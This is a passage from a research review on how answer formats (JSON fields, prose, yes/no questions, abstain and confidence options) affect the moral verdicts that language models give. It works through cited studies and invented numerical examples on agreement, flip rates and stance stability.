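The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and both the rise and the fall depend on that choice. For stated preferences, it filtered out weak comparisons. Each model answered 240 ordered pairs in five wordings, or 1,200 questions, so even a model that was neutral half the time gave 600 definite answers. If the discarded comparisons had been as informative as the rest, losing them should have made the ranking noisier and the correlation lower. The correlation rose instead, which suggests that the models' forced answers to those questions had little to do with what they chose in the dilemmas. The jump for Llama alone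 is weaker evidence than the rise across models, because unrelated rankings of 16 values often correlate by chance at around 0.26 in either direction.

Filtering out neutral answers works only if enough others remain. At 99% neutrality, only 12 of the 1,200 answers would remain to rank 16 values, and a value that won its only comparison would rank above one that won nine out of ten. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models above that level, but a model at 95% would still leave only 60 stated answers, and only 150 of the 3,000 dilemma choices if it was equally neutral there. The remaining dilemmas would also not be a random sample, because they are the ones where the model chose a side, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the values attached to them.

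The near-zero correlation is therefore poor evidence that models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues call the choices left after discarding neutral answers an unreliable summary, and recommend that future work model neutrality instead. Neutral answers could be counted as draws, as in chess ratings, although the researchers warn that many ties would prevent a full ranking of the values. The neutral options were also always listed last, so a tendency to pick later options could have inflated their share.

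Forced answers can still show which option a model prefers. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding an option such as "Prefer not to answer" rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points. The definite answers split nearly as they had before, which is also the assumption behind the 60% calculation.

### When models ignore the way out

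Models given a way to express indecision may not use it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 which of two patients should receive a kidney, given their ages, drinking habits and numbers of dependants. When the researchers added a coin-flip option, people used it in every kind of scenario, but the models seldom did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but much less than people.

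A coin flip is an imperfect way to express "it depends", because it still decides who gets the kidney. The researchers therefore tried other wordings, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". These changed how often some models were indecisive, but indecision remained rare. Each model could also see its earlier answers in the conversation, which may have encouraged it to keep choosing a patient.

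Training on human decisions made models express indecision more often, but usually not in the cases where people were undecided. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. None of the models had expressed indecision before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they failed to express indecision in more than 75% of the cases where the person had not.

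*Act or Escalate?* (2026) found almost the opposite using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. The models it tested escalated the decision in 68% to 100% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also tested in the kidney study, escalated about 98% of the time or more. The two studies used different dilemmas, but they also offered different ways to avoid choosing. Escalating leaves the choice to someone else, whereas flipping a coin means taking responsibility for a random outcome. How often a model abstains evidently depends on what abstaining would mean.

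Neither study can show how often the models should have abstained. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) had an answer key because it asked what a described character would think of an action, with "Yes", "No" and "Ambiguous" as the permitted answers. When the character endorsed both sides equally, the right answer was "Ambiguous". GPT-5 gave that answer 24% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 51%, and Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model, which did best, 63%. When the character saw both sides but favoured one, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time and the Mistral model 85%. GPT-5's main error was therefore giving a definite answer when the right one was "Ambiguous". Some models hedged throughout their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

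*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason why adding an "it depends" value may not be enough. When the information given did not settle a question about preferences, models answered by making assumptions, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. An explicit option for uncertainty stopped this in some settings but not in others. A model is unlikely to choose that option if it doesn't detect that the question is open.

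### Adding a compromise

A field with only two allowed values sometimes omits a definite answer that the model would prefer to either. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two courses of action to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept part of what each side wanted. The other reframed the conflict, for instance by bringing in someone left out of the original options. People and most of the 15 models chose the compromise more often than any other option.

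The models' choices depended heavily on who had written the two added options. When other people had written them, the models chose one of the two 41.0% of the time on average, compared with 60.4% for people. When GPT-5 had written them, the models averaged 82.0%, compared with 62.2% for people. Picking at random among the four options would give 50%, so the models chose the human-written additions slightly less often than chance. This means the models did not simply have a general preference for the middle way that the two-option version kept them from expressing.

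The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, which might explain part of the gap, but people's nearly constant rate across the two sets makes that less likely. Models may favour text that resembles their own. Choi and colleagues also note that their prompts emphasised ethics, feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have favoured the added options. If a developer adds "wrong_but_excusable" to the nurse's schema, the wording of that value will probably affect how often the model picks it, so that frequency would not measure how undecided the model had been between "wrong" and "acceptable".

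Free answers can also fall outside such a list. *D2VBench* (2026) examined 100 replies to everyday value dilemmas that judge models could not match to any listed option. In 62, the model referred the matter to the police, the courts or another formal channel. The other 38 offered general moral statements with too little practical detail to count as a course of action.

### The case for forcing a choice

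Hedging can hide differences between models. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) first tried scenarios with a selfish, a balanced and an altruistic option, and every model chose the balanced one every time. Andric then removed the balanced option, leaving choices such as keeping all of $100 or donating all of it. The 24 models tested this way chose the altruistic option between 48% and 85% of the time. The test had only 17 scenarios, so changing the answer to one moves a score by about 6 points, and the whole range amounts to a difference of six or seven scenarios.

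Andric concludes that forced choices reveal preferences that hedging conceals, but they can't capture a consistent preference for a middle option. If a model would always give away half the money, a forced choice between all and nothing shows only which extreme it picks when half is unavailable. That answer is useful for comparing priorities, but it would be misleading as a description of what the model would advise.

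*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection, using the question of whether a company should put profit or its employees' well-being first. The question doesn't specify how much each counts, so any single answer relies on weights from elsewhere, and a conditional answer may be the correct one. The same is true of honesty and mercy in the nurse's case. This is a problem for forced choice if the field should contain only what follows from the story, because a forced verdict then overstates how much the story settles. It isn't a problem if a researcher wants to measure which weights the model applies.

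Some decisions also have to be made. One kidney can go to only one patient, and a moderation system must either publish a post or hold it back. Abstaining leaves the outcome to the default. This is a good reason for an application to require an action, but it can record the model's evaluation separately, using one field for the evaluation, with "it depends" among its values, and another for what to do now.

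How much hedging a JSON field can suppress depends on how the question is asked. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva specified no format and didn't ask for a judgment, 21% of the replies contained no verdict. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that models asked to state a decision in prose nearly always commit to one.

### Ways to leave room in the field

The simplest remedy is an abstain value such as "no_verdict". It records that the model chose neither side but not why, unless the developer provides separate values for "equal" and "depends", as Mahajan and colleagues did. It also makes it easy for a model to avoid every hard case, as the balanced option did in Andric's pilot. Researchers may be tempted to delete the abstentions before calculating percentages. In the invented example, deleting them leaves 30 "wrong" answers out of 50, the same 60% that the forced choice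 produced. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the percentages for all three answers.

Guerdan and colleagues instead let the rater select every reasonable answer. In JSON, the field would hold a list, such as `["wrong", "acceptable"]` for the nurse. This would distinguish a model that finds both verdicts defensible from one that rejects the lie outright. However, a model could list every verdict to be safe, and the list would not include the conditions for each one.

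A value for "more information needed" covers only cases where a missing fact prevents a verdict. It is most useful with a text field naming the fact, because the developer can then supply it and ask again. Suppose the missing fact is whether there was time to phone the son. If the model answers "wrong" when told there was and "acceptable" when told there wasn't, the request was genuine. If it names another missing fact each time, it is using the value to avoid a verdict. The value doesn't suit cases where the model has all the facts and still finds the reasons balanced.

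A confidence field keeps the forced verdict and adds a number, as in `{"verdict": "wrong", "confidence": 55}`. Evidence about such numbers comes from non-moral tasks, where researchers can compare confidence with accuracy:

- *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.
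- *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signal that tracks a model's accuracy is almost unrelated to the one that tracks its stated confidence.
- *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence nevertheless helped predict when four models would abstain, even alongside a better-calibrated measure.

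On a moral question, the confidence score is also ambiguous. A 55 for the nurse could mean that the model doubts the facts or that it finds the reasons nearly balanced. If the confidence field comes after the verdict, the model may report a higher score because it has already given a verdict.

JSON also has the value null, which means that a field is empty. Null records even less than an abstain value, because a refusal, an inapplicable question and an undecided model all look the same. A program that flags only "wrong" will also let null through as if the verdict were "acceptable".

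*ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, points out that a model working from a format request alone can skip a difficult field or write null. Under constrained decoding, the model can write null only if the developer has allowed it in the schema. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, includes a prompt that tells the model to use the first value in the closed list when it can't find a required value, null isn't allowed, and the schema specifies no default. Under that rule, a judgment field whose list began with "wrong" would contain "wrong" for every case the model could not judge.

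## Whether structured answers agree with answers given in prose

The most direct test would be to ask a model for its verdict on the same moral cases in a JSON field and in prose, change nothing else, and count the verdicts that differ. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva came close, but their prose condition also dropped the request for a judgment, so the 55% flip rate they found without a format reflects both changes. Two other experiments compared JSON with prose, but on rule-based decisions and political surveys rather than moral cases. Others collected moral judgments in prose, but compared them with ratings, letters or yes/no answers instead of JSON.

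### Emotional stories and fixed rules

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional appeals sway language models applying fixed rules. Its nine cases covered loans, grade appeals and hospital triage. In one case, a loan underwriter must refuse anyone with a credit score below 680, and the applicant has 672. One version of the prompt adds the applicant's account of danger and insecure housing. Another adds a neutral passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden. Neither passage changes the credit score, so the right decision is to refuse both times.

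The main experiment used JSON, and the stories had almost no effect. Chun and Elkins then checked whether JSON was the reason, since a model that can write only "APPROVE" or "DENY" has no room to develop a sympathetic argument. They gave eight models the same cases with either the JSON prompt or an instruction to explain their reasoning and state a decision. Each model judged an emotional and a neutral version of nine cases 20 times in each format, for a total of 5,760 trials. A program extracted the decisions from the prose by searching for patterns such as an explicit label or bold type.

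Compared with the neutral passages, the emotional stories lowered the share of favourable decisions by 0.5 percentage points in JSON and 0.8 in prose, a difference of about 0.2 points before rounding. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true difference could be up to about 5 points in either direction. Even so, the JSON format does not seem to explain why the stories had so little effect.

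Chun and Elkins compared how much the emotional stories moved decisions in each format, but they did not check case by case whether the decisions matched. Their result therefore doesn't show that JSON and prose give the same verdicts. Suppose a model approves 30% of applications in JSON and 50% in prose, with or without an emotional story (invented numbers). The stories have no effect in either format, so the comparison would show perfect agreement, even though at least 20% of the verdicts would differ.

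Matching the answers case by case would probably have shown high agreement here, because the rules determine the answers. The four strongest models agreed with one another on 99.7% of decisions in the main experiment. Chun and Elkins also wrote three borderline cases, including one in which a student had finished 40% of an assignment and the rules required "substantial progress". In that case, the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, though the margin of error includes zero. For Llama 3 8B, it raised them by 50 points. The comparison with prose used only the nine clear cases, so it leaves out the borderline ones, which are most like the nurse's.

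### Predicting how people answer

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a survey answer from a language model. The model received a real respondent's traits, such as age, party and political ideology, and predicted that person's answer. The data came from four surveys in the United States and Germany, three on voting and one on social and cultural change. Ten open-weight models produced 32 million simulated answers.

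Three of the methods are directly relevant to comparing JSON with prose. The first forced the model to return a JSON object containing only the chosen answer, and the second added a reasoning field before the answer. In the third, the model wrote freely, and a second call to the same model coded the reply into the same kind of JSON object, much like the two-pass reformatting used on mathematics problems. The table shows how much each method improved the F1 score over a common older method, which reads the answer from the probabilities of the first token. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and here gives equal weight to each answer option. The last column uses a version of kappa to show how well each method's answers agreed with each other when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their text with letters. It covers only the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

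| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US attitudes, 2021 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, answer only | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015, not significant | 0.74 |
| JSON, reasoning first | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
| Prose, then coded | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 | 0.76 |

The JSON object with only an answer predicted votes best and was about as stable as coded prose. Stability depended much more on the size of the model than on which of these two methods was used. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, stability was 0.18 for the answer-only JSON and 0.20 for coded prose. Reading the first token scored only 0.27 even in the largest models.

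These results count against the idea that JSON answers are inherently less dependable than prose. But the stability column compares each method only with itself, so JSON and prose could both be stable and still disagree about particular people.

Predicting a person's answer also differs from reporting one's own view. The prompt instructed the model to act as a political scientist predicting responses. If the description was of a strong Republican from Texas, the answer "Trump" was an estimate of how such people vote, and a different description should have produced a different answer. Whether a prediction is correct depends on how the person voted, which is a fact outside the model, but no such fact exists for the model's verdict on the nurse. Ahnert and colleagues state that they aimed to simulate people, not to evaluate the model, and they leave open whether their findings carry over to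 studies of a model's alignment.

A format could improve a model's predictions and, for the same reason, distort the record of its own views. In Parikh's word-choice experiment, asking for JSON moved answers towards the most common one. That shift could help a model guess how a strong Democrat voted, since the most common answer is usually right, but if the model were asked for its own opinion of a merciful lie, the shift would replace an unusual opinion with a conventional one.

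### Stating a moral decision in prose

The best evidence about moral decisions in prose comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Besides asking the yes/no and letter questions, Huang showed the models each dilemma with its two courses of action and had them say in their own words what they would do. The prompt offered no labels or scale. Two judge models from different families coded each reply as choosing the course with the better overall consequences, choosing the one that follows a moral rule, or making no clear commitment.

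Both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. They gave the same code to 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a course of action at all. Changing the order or names of the judges' categories did not reverse any committed verdict.

Transcription went much worse in the Reddit study than in Huang's. The Reddit study's coding model had to find one of five verdicts in replies that often offered advice instead, while Huang's judges had to recognise which of two actions a reply had chosen. Prose is therefore easy to transcribe when the prompt asks for a choice between two stated actions, and much harder when a reader has to infer a judgment from advice.

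The high rate of commitment partly reflects the same prompt. Presenting two courses of action and asking which the model would take makes "it depends" a less likely answer than an open question about the nurse's conduct does. A decision can also differ from an evaluation. A model might write that it would tell the dying patient her son was coming, and still think it wrong to deceive her.

Huang compared the decisions coded from prose with two other measures. For the first, the models rated the acceptability of each course of action in separate requests, using 24 combinations of scale, direction and wording. The difference between the average ratings of the two courses gave a stance between −1 and 1. The second measure was the stance from the balanced yes/no questions. Across 21 model configurations, the prose decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with each measure.

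This suggests that all three methods measure much the same stance. However, the yes/no measure averages many questions with opposite wordings and option orders, whereas an application usually fills a judgment field once. If a model writes "no" to nearly everything, a single answer would match its prose decisions much less closely. The experiment also had no JSON condition, so it can only be inferred whether a balanced set of JSON fields would match prose equally well.

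### When "yes" contradicts its own sentence

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) extended this comparison to six languages. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models to questions about up to 105 short stories, most of them from a published set of moral vignettes. The models answered in one free sentence, in a sentence opening with a verdict word, in a sentence opening with "yes" or "no", or with a single letter. Each letter stood for a complete statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", so this format is the closest of the four to a coded value in a JSON field.

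The researchers coded many of the replies in two ways. A fixed rule converted the opening "yes" or "no" into a judgment, and a judge model coded what the whole sentence asserted. They gave each story a score from 0 to 1, averaged over opposite wordings of the question. The table shows how closely the scores matched, as a median across the 48 combinations of model and language.

| Answers compared | Correlation | Average difference per story |
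|---|---|---|
| Free sentence and single letter | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Free sentence and sentence opening with a verdict | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Free sentence and opening "yes" or "no" | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| After a negative question: opening "yes" or "no" and the sentence it begins | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| After a negative question: that sentence and a free sentence | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The low figure in the fourth row comes from questions such as "Do you not agree with what the nurse did?" A model that condemns her might write "Yes, I do not agree" or "No, I do not agree". Both sentences express the same judgment, but the fixed rule counts the first as approval. The rule's reading of the opening word conflicted with the judge model's reading of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. Stronger judge models confirmed the sentence reading in 93% to 96% of the conflicts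 after negative questions. After plain questions, they matched the opening word in about half of the conflicts, so the 3.3% is partly due to the first judge's errors.

The fourth row therefore shows a failure to read the answer correctly, since the models' sentences still matched their free sentences. How often the rule failed depended on small differences in wording. In English, the opening word followed the rule 99% of the time after questions beginning "Don't you think", but only 22% of the time after "Do you not agree" or "Do you not oppose". A true/false field with a negation in its name, such as "is_not_wrong", might cause similar confusion, although the experiment did not include JSON fields. A developer could check for this by comparing the field's value with the explanation in the same object.

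The correlations above 0.9 are between scores that average answers to opposite wordings and exclude answers that took no side. The letter scores also average both orders of the options. For yes/no answers to plain questions, using only one of the wordings would have moved the score by about 0.11 on average, because of a bias towards "no". Answers that took no side made up 15% of the free sentences but only 1% of the letter answers, so a letter often recorded a definite judgment where a free sentence might have been conditional.

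Much of the agreement also arises because all the models condemn the clear violations and accept the harmless acts, which makes any two formats correlate. When Huang and colleagues removed the average score for each story and for each model, the median correlation between answers in free sentences and answers given as letters fell from 0.92 to 0.49. Two formats can thus agree well on which acts are worse but much less on how one model differs from the others, and a study that ranks models by strictness depends on agreement about those differences.

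Letters seemed to show what is distinctive about a model at least as well as prose did. After removing the shared views, the researchers looked for the closest match to each model's answers in each language. The closest match was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases with letters and 15 of 48 with free sentences, compared with about 5 expected by chance. One possible reason is that 81% of the free-sentence scores were exactly 0 or 1, compared with 49% of the letter scores. A model that condemns an act in every sentence it writes might still choose the opposite letter in some runs, which makes its letter score more detailed. This extra detail could reflect how firmly the model holds its view or a stable habit of choosing certain letters, although balancing the wordings and orders should remove much of that habit.

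### How a high correlation can hide changed verdicts

A correlation of 0.9 between two formats is compatible with the flip rates of 20% or more in the Reddit study, because a correlation depends mostly on the cases that are furthest apart.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher has a model judge 100 moral cases many times in JSON and many times in prose, and scores each case in each format by the share of runs that return "wrong". Forty cases score 0 in both formats and forty score 1 in both. The model is undecided about the other twenty, of which ten score 0.4 in JSON and 0.6 in prose, and ten score the reverse.

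The average score is 0.5 in both formats, and the scores are equally spread out. The correlation is therefore

r = Σ(x − 0.5)(y − 0.5) / Σ(x − 0.5)²

where x is a case's score in JSON and y is its score in prose. Each of the 80 settled cases adds 0.25 to the top and the bottom, for a total of 20. Each of the 20 undecided cases subtracts 0.01 from the top and adds 0.01 to the bottom. The correlation is 19.8 / 20.2, or 0.98. But if the researcher takes the more common answer as the verdict, all 20 undecided cases flip, so the flip rate is 20%.

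If the researcher ran each case only once per format, an undecided case would give different verdicts in JSON and prose 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). It would also give different verdicts in two JSON runs 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Across all 100 cases, the flip rate would be 10.4% and the noise floor 9.6%. The same change of format flips a fifth of the majority verdicts, but with single runs the flip rate would be only 0.8 percentage points above the noise floor.

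A correlation can also make agreement look worse than it is. If a model's ratings of 18 dilemmas are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and its prose always chooses the side that its ratings favour, the correlation between the two is still only 0.87, because the prose has just two possible values while the ratings have many. This equals the median correlation in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which used 18 dilemmas for its main comparisons. The real ratings were not evenly spaced, so the example doesn't prove that the prose and the ratings always favoured the same side, but it does show that a correlation of 0.87 doesn't imply frequent disagreement.

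For this reason, Huang and colleagues also report the average difference per story, which a high correlation can hide. That difference is only 0.04 in the invented example, smaller than the 0.10 they found between free sentences and letters. This measure can't replace a flip rate either, because a move from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the majority verdict, while a move from 0.6 to 1 does not.

The right measure of agreement depends on how someone uses the field. A high correlation is enough for a researcher who wants to rank acts from most to least objectionable. Someone running a moderation system that removes every post marked "wrong" also needs to know how many individual verdicts would change if the model answered in prose, and the published correlations do not give that number.

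### Short choices and long arguments

Another problem is that longer prose may discuss many values without stating a verdict. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values models favoured in short choices with those they favoured in long answers. They tested five families of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, before and after training to follow instructions and human preferences.

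In the short version, the models chose one of two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, they decided whether a character called Emma should publicly disclose her health status. Disclosing it expresses values such as honesty and courage, while keeping it secret expresses privacy and independence. Nair and Wang estimated each model's preference for each of 301 values with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team games. Each action is a team, its values are the players, and the action the model chooses is the winning team.

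For the long version, the models had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. GPT-4o then identified the arguments and the values behind them. A value scored higher the earlier it tended to appear.

Preferences from short choices correlated only weakly with those from long answers, and training improved the match modestly. Preferences from 10- and 20-argument answers matched each other better than they matched those from five-argument answers. Part of the inconsistency is therefore between prose answers of different lengths, so a researcher checking a field against "the prose answer" has to decide how long that answer should be.

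The correlations could be weak even if the models made the same decisions in both versions, because preferences were measured by the action chosen in the short version and by the order of the arguments in the long one. For example, a model might choose secrecy for Emma in the short version, then write a long answer that opens with honesty, explains why privacy matters more in her situation, and also recommends secrecy. The short answer would be scored as favoring privacy and the long answer as favoring honesty. The models also made their short choices without seeing which values the dataset had attached to each action.

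Arguments for the values a model preferred tended to be less specific than arguments for the values it ranked lower, so the amount of detail was not a reliable sign of support either. Nair and Wang looked for an explanation in Qwen's answers and found that some arguments for lower-ranked values included counterarguments. One passage argued for avoiding conflict with a friend, then added that this approach neglects respect and trust. Someone transcribing such an answer could easily record the position it describes at length instead of the one it supports.

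According to Didenko and colleagues, earlier studies also disagree about which way a closed list of answers shifts a model's responses. They cite a survey study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in which the models' choices came close to random after correction for order and label biases. They also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues, in which cultural patterns became stronger once models no longer had to choose from a list. These findings are compatible if a closed list adds biases that hide a preference the model expresses more clearly in prose. But prose answers can also lack a clear preference. In a spot check that Didenko and colleagues cite from another cultural benchmark, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side.

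The gap that Nair and Wang found may be due less to length than to the difference between general values and particular choices. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared several methods of measuring a model's values and found that the results correlated only weakly with the model's preferred actions. If even values measured with short answers predict a model's choices poorly, then a long answer that emphasises honesty is weak evidence that a field containing "acceptable" misrecords the model's verdict on the nurse.

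## Whether a stable moral evaluation lies behind the field

If a JSON field and a prose answer disagree about the nurse, it matters whether the model has a view of her that one of them misrepresents. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang treats a model as having a stance on each case, which the format shifts one way or the other. If so, measurements that use different kinds of answer should agree, and averaging over balanced formats should cancel the shifts.

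Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that the case and the task jointly produce the verdict, an effect they call moral scaffolding. On this view, no format is neutral, and changing the task should shift verdicts in a consistent direction, even if repeated runs in any one format reliably give the same verdict.

Mahajan and colleagues suspect that many preferences are indeterminate, so there is nothing definite to measure. If so, we would expect a model to decline to choose when it can, and its forced answers to be poor predictors of its other choices.

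### Asking for a number in 24 ways

The strongest evidence for a recoverable stance comes from the ratings that Huang compared with prose decisions. Each rating came from a separate request, so a model could not make its answers match. The requests used a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and either end of the scale could be the favourable one. They asked whether a course was acceptable, whether it was right, or whether one should take it. With two courses of action to rate in each dilemma, that makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 forms. Huang converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1 and defined the stance as

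θ = average rating of the action − average rating of the alternative

If a model gave the nurse's lie an average of 0.7 and the truth 0.4, its stance would be 0.3 in favour of the lie.

The cross-form spread measures how much the stance varies between forms, as the standard deviation of the forms' estimates after subtracting the variation from rerunning the same form. Across the 23 model configurations, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The bias in ordinary yes/no questions reached −0.91 on a scale of the same length.

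Generalisability measures how well a single form, picked at random, preserves the differences between dilemmas:

G = variance between dilemmas / (variance between dilemmas + variance between forms)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the published stances have a standard deviation of about 0.46 across dilemmas, and the typical spread between forms is 0.14, so G is roughly 0.46² / (0.46² + 0.14²), or 0.92. The reported values of G range from 0.79 to 0.97 and depend on the choice of dilemmas as well as the model. If the standard deviation across dilemmas had been only 0.14, the same spread between forms would have given a G of 0.5.

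In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation came from differences between the forms, so rerunning a form would not have reduced the spread much. The largest part came from switching between "acceptable", "right" and "should". These words don't mean quite the same thing. Someone could find the nurse's lie acceptable without thinking that she should tell it. Some of the spread may therefore come from differences in what was asked rather than from inconsistent answers.

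### Could the ratings agree for another reason?

All 24 forms ask for a whole number, so they could share a bias. Subtracting one rating from the other would cancel a general tendency to give high numbers. But if a model gave low ratings to any course of action whose description mentions a death, that bias would appear in every form and look like a stance.

Nineteen of the twenty dilemmas also use the exact wording of published ones, so a model might be reproducing an answer from its training data.

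The prose decisions matched the ratings well without using a scale, which gives some reassurance about the numbers. They help less with the concern that the models may have already known the dilemmas, because the prose decisions were about the same ones. Gemini 3 Flash's responses to a dilemma set in Rwanda partly address that concern. It rated the sacrificial action at +0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.67, and it defended the same choice in prose, so its stance was not an answer that all the models had learned.

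Two open-weight models outside the main comparison had much less stable ratings. Qwen3.6-35B had a G of 0.42 without reasoning and 0.86 with it. Nemotron 3 Nano had a G of 0.28, partly because its ratings barely distinguished one dilemma from another. For a model like that, the indeterminate view may be right.

### Why formats matter most in undecided cases

Huang links the stance to yes/no answers with a logistic model. For two forms that push in opposite directions, the probabilities of endorsing the action are

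p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The shift m is how far the format moves the model, in the same units as the stance. The width s is how gradually the answers change from "no" to "yes" as the stance rises. A model with a small s switches abruptly, and one with a large s gives mixed answers over a wide range of cases.

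With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the model gives:

| Stance θ | Form that pushes towards the action | Form that pushes against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | σ(2.5) = 92% | σ(−1.5) = 18% |
| 0.3 | σ(5) = 99% | σ(1) = 73% |
| 0.8 | σ(10) > 99% | σ(6) > 99% |

The push is equally strong in all three rows. It has no visible effect at a stance of 0.8, because the model is already almost certain to endorse the action, but it determines the verdict at 0.05. In general, the more common verdict differs between the two forms whenever the stance lies between −m and m.

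Rerunning a prompt doesn't reveal how close a case is to the tie. If s were 0.03 instead of 0.1, the model with a stance of 0.05 would endorse the action more than 99.9% of the time under one form and less than 1% under the other. Its noise floor would be close to zero under both forms. This may be why GPT-4.1 was so consistent on reruns in the Reddit study but not when the protocol changed.

A test set of easy cases can hide the problem. Suppose 90 of 100 cases have a stance of 0.8 and the other 10 have a stance of 0.05. With the same m and s as in the table, the two forms differ by an average of 7.6 percentage points. If the proportions are reversed, the average difference is 67 points, even though the model is equally susceptible in both tests.

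The same problem appears in real results. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had almost no yes-no bias, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close enough to its tie for a bias to show. Its estimated shift for the word was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.09. Gemini 3 Flash also showed little bias, but only three dilemmas were near its tie, and in the fitted model the low figure results from large shifts for word and position in opposite directions. A developer who used Gemini 3 Flash on harder cases, or with the options in another order, might see much more bias.

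Huang also used the fitted logistic model to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before decoding any of its yes/no answers to them. The predicted word bias was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position bias was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of only 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed biases. Reusing the position bias from the old dilemmas would have worked better than the logistic model did. The model may therefore help a developer estimate overall bias, but it can't yet identify which verdicts would change.

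### What averaging assumes

If the two pushes are equal and opposite, averaging the two forms always gives the right direction. In the first row of the table, the average of 92% and 18% is 55%, which is slightly in favour of the action, like the stance of 0.05.

But a model that leans slightly against the action could produce the same two percentages. If its stance were −0.05 and the forms shifted it by +0.3 and −0.1, the formula would again give σ(2.5) and σ(−1.5). The average would still be 55%, which is now on the wrong side of 50%. The two yes/no forms alone can't distinguish these models. The graded ratings can, but only if they have no shift of their own.

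The scaffolding view is strongest here. An average depends on which formats are included, and their effects may not cancel out. In the Reddit study, changing the protocol mostly shifted verdicts toward clearing the narrator, so including more of those protocols in the average would have made the model's estimated stance more lenient.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that verdicts could stay the same after small changes to a story and still depend on the task. Trivial edits and added persuasive sentences changed about 9% of the verdicts that blamed only the narrator, but in the protocol experiment, about 80% of such verdicts changed at least once across the four protocols. That is hard to explain if verdicts change only in nearly undecided cases.

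Part of the gap arises because one result counts one change at a time and the other counts any change across four protocols. One of those four also presented the bare post without requesting a judgment. Huang's forms all pose the same decision, so a defender of the stance view could say that the bare post sets a different task. The two views therefore differ partly over which formats count as equivalent. Huang's approach seems reasonable for a field that replaces "wrong or not wrong" with "not wrong or wrong". It is less clear that a JSON verdict and a conversational reply to a distressed user measure the same thing.

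The Reddit results also support Huang's point about undecided cases. The predicted chance that an edit to the story would flip the verdict was 15% to 25% on posts where a model gave nearly the same verdict in repeated runs, and 35% to 55% on posts where its verdicts were more mixed.

### How much is indeterminate?

When a stance is near zero, there is little evaluation to recover, whichever view is right. With a spread of 0.14 between forms, an average over the twelve pairs of ratings has a margin of error of about 0.08, so a stance of 0.05 can't be distinguished from no stance. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's stances were clearer than that, with three of the 18 within 0.1 of zero.

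Mahajan and colleagues found that models were far more neutral when comparing values in the abstract. They also tested whether a model's stated ranking of 16 values guided its choices by putting that ranking in the system prompt before giving the model the dilemmas. If the ranking described the model's priorities, adding it should not have worsened the match between ranking and choices. However, the match rarely improved and often got worse, and it consistently got worse for the Claude models.

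A simpler possible explanation for that result is that a list of 16 values is hard to apply. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of prompt improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Another of their results suggests that preferences become more definite as models improve. When models could give neutral answers about values but had to choose in the dilemmas, the more capable models' rankings matched better, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models.

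The format changes a model's judgment only when the model is undecided and the format pushes it toward one answer. GPT-5.4 mini was undecided, but its judgments didn't follow the format.

### Tests of coherence within one format

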